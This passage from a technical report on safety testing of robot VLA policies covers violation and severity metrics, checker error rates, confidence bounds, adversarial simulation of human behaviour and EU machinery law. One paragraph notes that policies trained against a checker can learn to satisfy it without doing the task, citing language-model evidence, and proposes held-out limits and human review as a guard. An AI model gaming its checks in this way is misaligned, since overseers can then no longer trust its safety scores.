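*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success and safety diverge. It ran 24 VLA policies on LIBERO, the simulated kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, or both, and checked each run against up to eight limits. For example, the arm may not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons (about the weight of 20 kilograms), move an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilt something it carries by more than 15 degrees. Limits that conflict with the task don't apply, so a robot may tilt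 a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

On LIBERO, fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs but broke a limit in 18 to 28 percent. In the kitchens, 38 to 56 percent of a policy's successful runs were unsafe. More successful policies were hardly safer. Among five policies tested from the same starting states, success ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52 percent.

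A robot can also fail a task without being careful. Robots broke a limit in 58 percent of failed runs, compared with 22 percent of successful ones. Another benchmark, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), similarly found that weaker models fail more dangerously.

A count of violations treats a force of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also score severity:

severity = min(1, (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit))

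The severity score for contact force rises linearly from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at the severe value of 400 newtons, and stays at 1 above that. A force of 201 newtons therefore scores 0.005, and 300 newtons scores 0.5. Each run gets the score of its worst violation. In the kitchens, π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12 percent of runs, but the highest average severity.

The violation rates depend on the chosen limits, although moderate changes to the limits changed the ranking of the policies little. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so that limit may be too strict for the task. The scenes contained no people, and the simulator only roughly calculates brief impacts. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate between 6 and 34 percent.

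Even a full list of physical violations leaves out the failures that begin with an instruction. A test for the kitchen robot should record at least the following:

| Record | Example | What a test misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | The arm touches the cook | Harm on the way to a successful result |
| Severity and duration | The arm presses with 300 newtons for half a second | The difference between a brushed sleeve and a trapped hand |
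| Unrequested actions | The robot lights the stove after an empty instruction | Everything the robot does other than the requested task |
| Refusals, correct and mistaken | The robot declines to microwave the metal bowl, or the plastic one | The difference between refusing a dangerous task and fumbling it |
| Requests for help, necessary and unnecessary | The robot asks which bowl to use | Whether people will still be answering after a month |

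To measure refusals, testers need matched instructions that differ only in the defect or the danger. They also need to sample forces often. In Fan and colleagues' runs, excessive force typically lasted a single control step on LIBERO and at most a fifth of a second in the kitchens, and it built up little beforehand. A monitor triggered by rising force would have almost no time to react.

### What automatic checkers miss

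Most tests rely on automatic checkers because nobody can watch thousands of runs. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, including human judgement, written rules and neural networks. It found that the fewer resources and less time a judgement takes, the less a good score indicates about the task.

The success checks in LIBERO and similar benchmarks are among the easiest to run, and they use exact positions from the simulator to test where objects end up. A real robot has to estimate those positions from camera images, which makes the same check less reliable. In some newer systems, a model writes the rules. One of them, Code-as-Monitor, confirms that each generated program runs, but not that its rule matches what the task requires. A program that checks a knife's height would pass this test even if the danger came from the direction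 of the point.

Testing a policy inside a world model adds another source of error, because the generated video may show a robot delivering plates safely when the real robot would have dropped them. Someone then has to judge both whether the video is faithful and whether the robot did well.

Wan and colleagues note that benchmarks report a policy's success rate far more often than the error rate of the checker used to measure it. Suppose a checker misses 30 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 3 percent of safe ones. If 2 percent of runs are unsafe, it flags 4.3 percent of all runs. If engineers then reduce unsafe runs to 1 percent, it still flags 3.7 percent, because false alarms hide most of the improvement.

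Training a policy against a checker makes the checker less reliable as a test of that policy. Fan and colleagues used their eight limits to sort successful runs of π₀.₅ into safe and unsafe ones, then trained the policy to prefer the safe ones. On new starting states, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training runs, while success fell only from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The gain is useful, but the same limits supplied both the training labels and the final score, so the score would not have changed if the policy had learned to cause some harm that the limits don't cover.

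Wan and colleagues also point out that such training breaks exchangeability, because the policy's runs now differ from those used to calibrate the checker. They cite evidence, so far only from language models, that a model can learn to satisfy a check without doing the task. Engineers could guard against this by keeping a second set of limits out of training and having people watch a random sample of runs.

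### What 200 clean runs prove

Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 200 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. A single failure in the 200 would raise that upper limit to about 2.4 percent. If the checker counting failures misses 30 percent of them, the true rate could be as high as 2.1 percent even if it records no failures.

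A failure rate of 1.5 percent is far too high for a robot that performs 2,000 actions a day. If each trial is one action, such as picking up a plate, the robot could pass 200 trials without a failure and still fail 30 times a day. To be 95 percent confident of less than one failure a year, engineers would need about 2.2 million actions without a failure. That would take one robot three years, or a hundred robots eleven days.

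Robots need to be tested in many different homes, because repeated trials in one home are not independent. If engineers run 20 trials in each of ten kitchens, and the layout of a kitchen decides whether the robot fails, the 200 trials count as only ten independent cases. Even if the robot never fails in those ten kitchens, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of kitchens where it would fail is 26 percent. A simulator can run millions of trials overnight, but the resulting limit applies only to simulated kitchens and cooks.

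Choosing a version by its test results also weakens the evidence. A robot with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 200 trials without a failure. If a team tests 20 equally bad versions and releases the first one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent, so the released version needs a fresh set of trials.

### Adding up separate guarantees

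A complete robot usually relies on several components, each with its own guarantee. Suppose the kitchen robot misreads the instruction in at most 5 percent of runs, its warning system misses a danger in at most 5 percent, and it mispredicts the cook's path in at most 10 percent. The probability that at least one of these errors happens in a run is then at most

5% + 5% + 10% = 20%

This is safe because the sum counts a run with one error once and a run with two errors twice, so it can be too high but never too low. This holds even if the errors are related, for example when a noisy evening makes the robot mishear and the cook hurry. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 18.8 percent, so assuming independence would lower it only slightly.

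The three percentages have to describe the same unit, here a complete run, and hold when the components work together. If engineers calibrated the warning system on runs in which the robot understood every instruction, its 5 percent figure may not hold when the robot misreads an instruction and drives somewhere unusual.

The 20 percent refers to errors, not accidents. Many errors, such as fetching the wrong mug, do no harm, and some accidents, such as a pan slipping out of the gripper, involve none of the three errors. Engineers can measure harm directly, and often get a lower figure, by testing the whole robot and counting harmful runs. If 6 of 200 independent runs cause harm, the measured rate is 3 percent and the 95 percent upper limit is just under 6 percent. This can be well below 20 percent because overlapping errors count only once, and a mistake doesn't count if another component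 catches it before it causes harm.

Calibrating the whole system together also avoids dividing the allowed error among its components, which would require a larger margin for each. To keep the total error within 5 percent using three separate guarantees, engineers could allow about 1.7 percent per component, but each would then need at least 59 calibration runs. If they instead score each complete run by how far the robot intruded into the protected space around a person, a single 5 percent allowance covers all three errors, and the usual 19 runs are enough. However, they have to repeat the calibration whenever any component changes, and the result doesn't show which component caused a problem.

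### Simulating people who make mistakes

Testers can simulate human mistakes in several ways. The easiest is to add random noise to the simulated person's behavior, much as RobustRLlib disturbs sensors and motors, but real mistakes, such as missed dangers and late takeovers, often follow patterns. An adversary can instead choose the human movements that make the robot perform worst. This finds failures quickly, but almost any robot will fail if the simulated person can move an arm in front of it at any speed.

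*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) searches for human behaviour that is harmful but still plausible. In its simulated task, a robot arm scratches a seated person's itch. Only the person knows where the itch is, and the robot loses reward for touching any other part of the body. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the robots succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person they had trained with.

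Their method, RIGID, then trains new simulated people, H, to

maximise: −R(robot, H) − λ D(H, H₀)

where R is the robot's reward, H₀ is the original simulated person, and D measures how much the new person's movements differ from the original's. To estimate D, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart. The weight λ sets how naturally the new person has to move. At λ = 0, the person simply sabotages the robot, while at a very high λ, the person moves almost exactly like the original.

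RIGID repeats this for many values of λ. Each result has a naturalness score, the share of movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's, and a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the robot did. The natural-adversarial frontier is the curve joining the worst results found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under this curve means a more robust robot.

The robots that had succeeded nearly every time failed often against people with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Two robots trained identically except for the random seed also had different frontiers. A member of the team then used virtual reality to try to make both robots fail. The robot whose frontier had the larger area was easier to make fail, because simply stretching out an arm sent it into an unstable rotation.

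He and colleagues also tested the frontier with eight novices, who worked with the robots in virtual reality. Their movements, like the expert's, all fell inside the frontier, so RIGID had found worse failures than people produced at the same level of naturalness. Fifteen novices then compared RIGID's movements with those of the earlier users and judged both sets about equally close to the original person's movements.

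These user tests support the method, but they were small. Even if none of eight people crosses the frontier, up to 31 percent of the population might. Studies of physical corrections typically had 12 participants. By the same calculation, even if none of them comes to harm, as many as 22 percent of people could move in a way that leads to harm.

Finally, He and colleagues compared ways of training the robot:

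| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with the original person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Varied simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM (learns a representation of different human behaviours) | 0.668 | 95% |
| Extra training on the failures RIGID found | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper describes both earlier methods as more robust than ordinary training, but PALM's area is larger, so it was less robust by this measure. Training on RIGID's failures worked best, although the test also came from RIGID. Testing on failures found by another search method, or by real users, would be a fairer comparison.

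Naturalness here means similarity to one simulated person. The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it can't detect an unnatural hesitation or a late reaction. For the kitchen robot, engineers could train the discriminator on recordings of real cooks, including the timing of their movements. But a natural movement isn't necessarily common, so engineers can use the frontier to rank robots but not to estimate an accident rate.

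### What standards and law require

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1, *Robotics* (2025), excludes household robots and service robots in places open to the public, though ANSI notes that its principles can be used for other robots. Part 2 covers integrating robots into workplaces. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision clarified the functional safety requirements and added requirements for robots that work alongside people.

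Neither part's published scope mentions learned safety functions. Separate technical reports, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, give guidance on those. IBF Solutions describes that report as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery is more specific, and it applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to assess it, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. Several of the regulation's other requirements match problems with robots that learn from people:

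- Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations.
- The machine must not start unexpectedly, as many VLA policies do after an empty instruction.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This would seem to rule out letting a careless push reduce the robot's clearance from a child.
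- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- The design should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which makes it hard to rely on a supervisor who is always ready to take over.

These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art can't meet them, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible. They set no maximum failure rate, so they don't specify how many failure-free test runs are enough. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or might also include systems that stopped learning before then. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers a safety filter with a frozen neural network.

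The kitchen robot may be exempt because the regulation excludes many household appliances that other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover. The same robot sold to a restaurant would probably have to comply.

The EU's AI Act was going to apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 instead requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that until then, manufacturers can rely on standards developed for the AI Act, and that the machinery regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full.

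Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers facing two years of uncertainty. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that could show the driver why. From January 2027, the machinery regulation will require self-evolving safety software to record data on its decisions and keep the data for a year. But the records are only for manufacturers to demonstrate compliance to the authorities, so the driver might still not get an explanation.

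The amendment also lets EU countries permit real-world tests of such products before they go on sale. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer must first agree on a test plan with the responsible authority. Such tests could show how ordinary people move around a robot, which simulations can only approximate.
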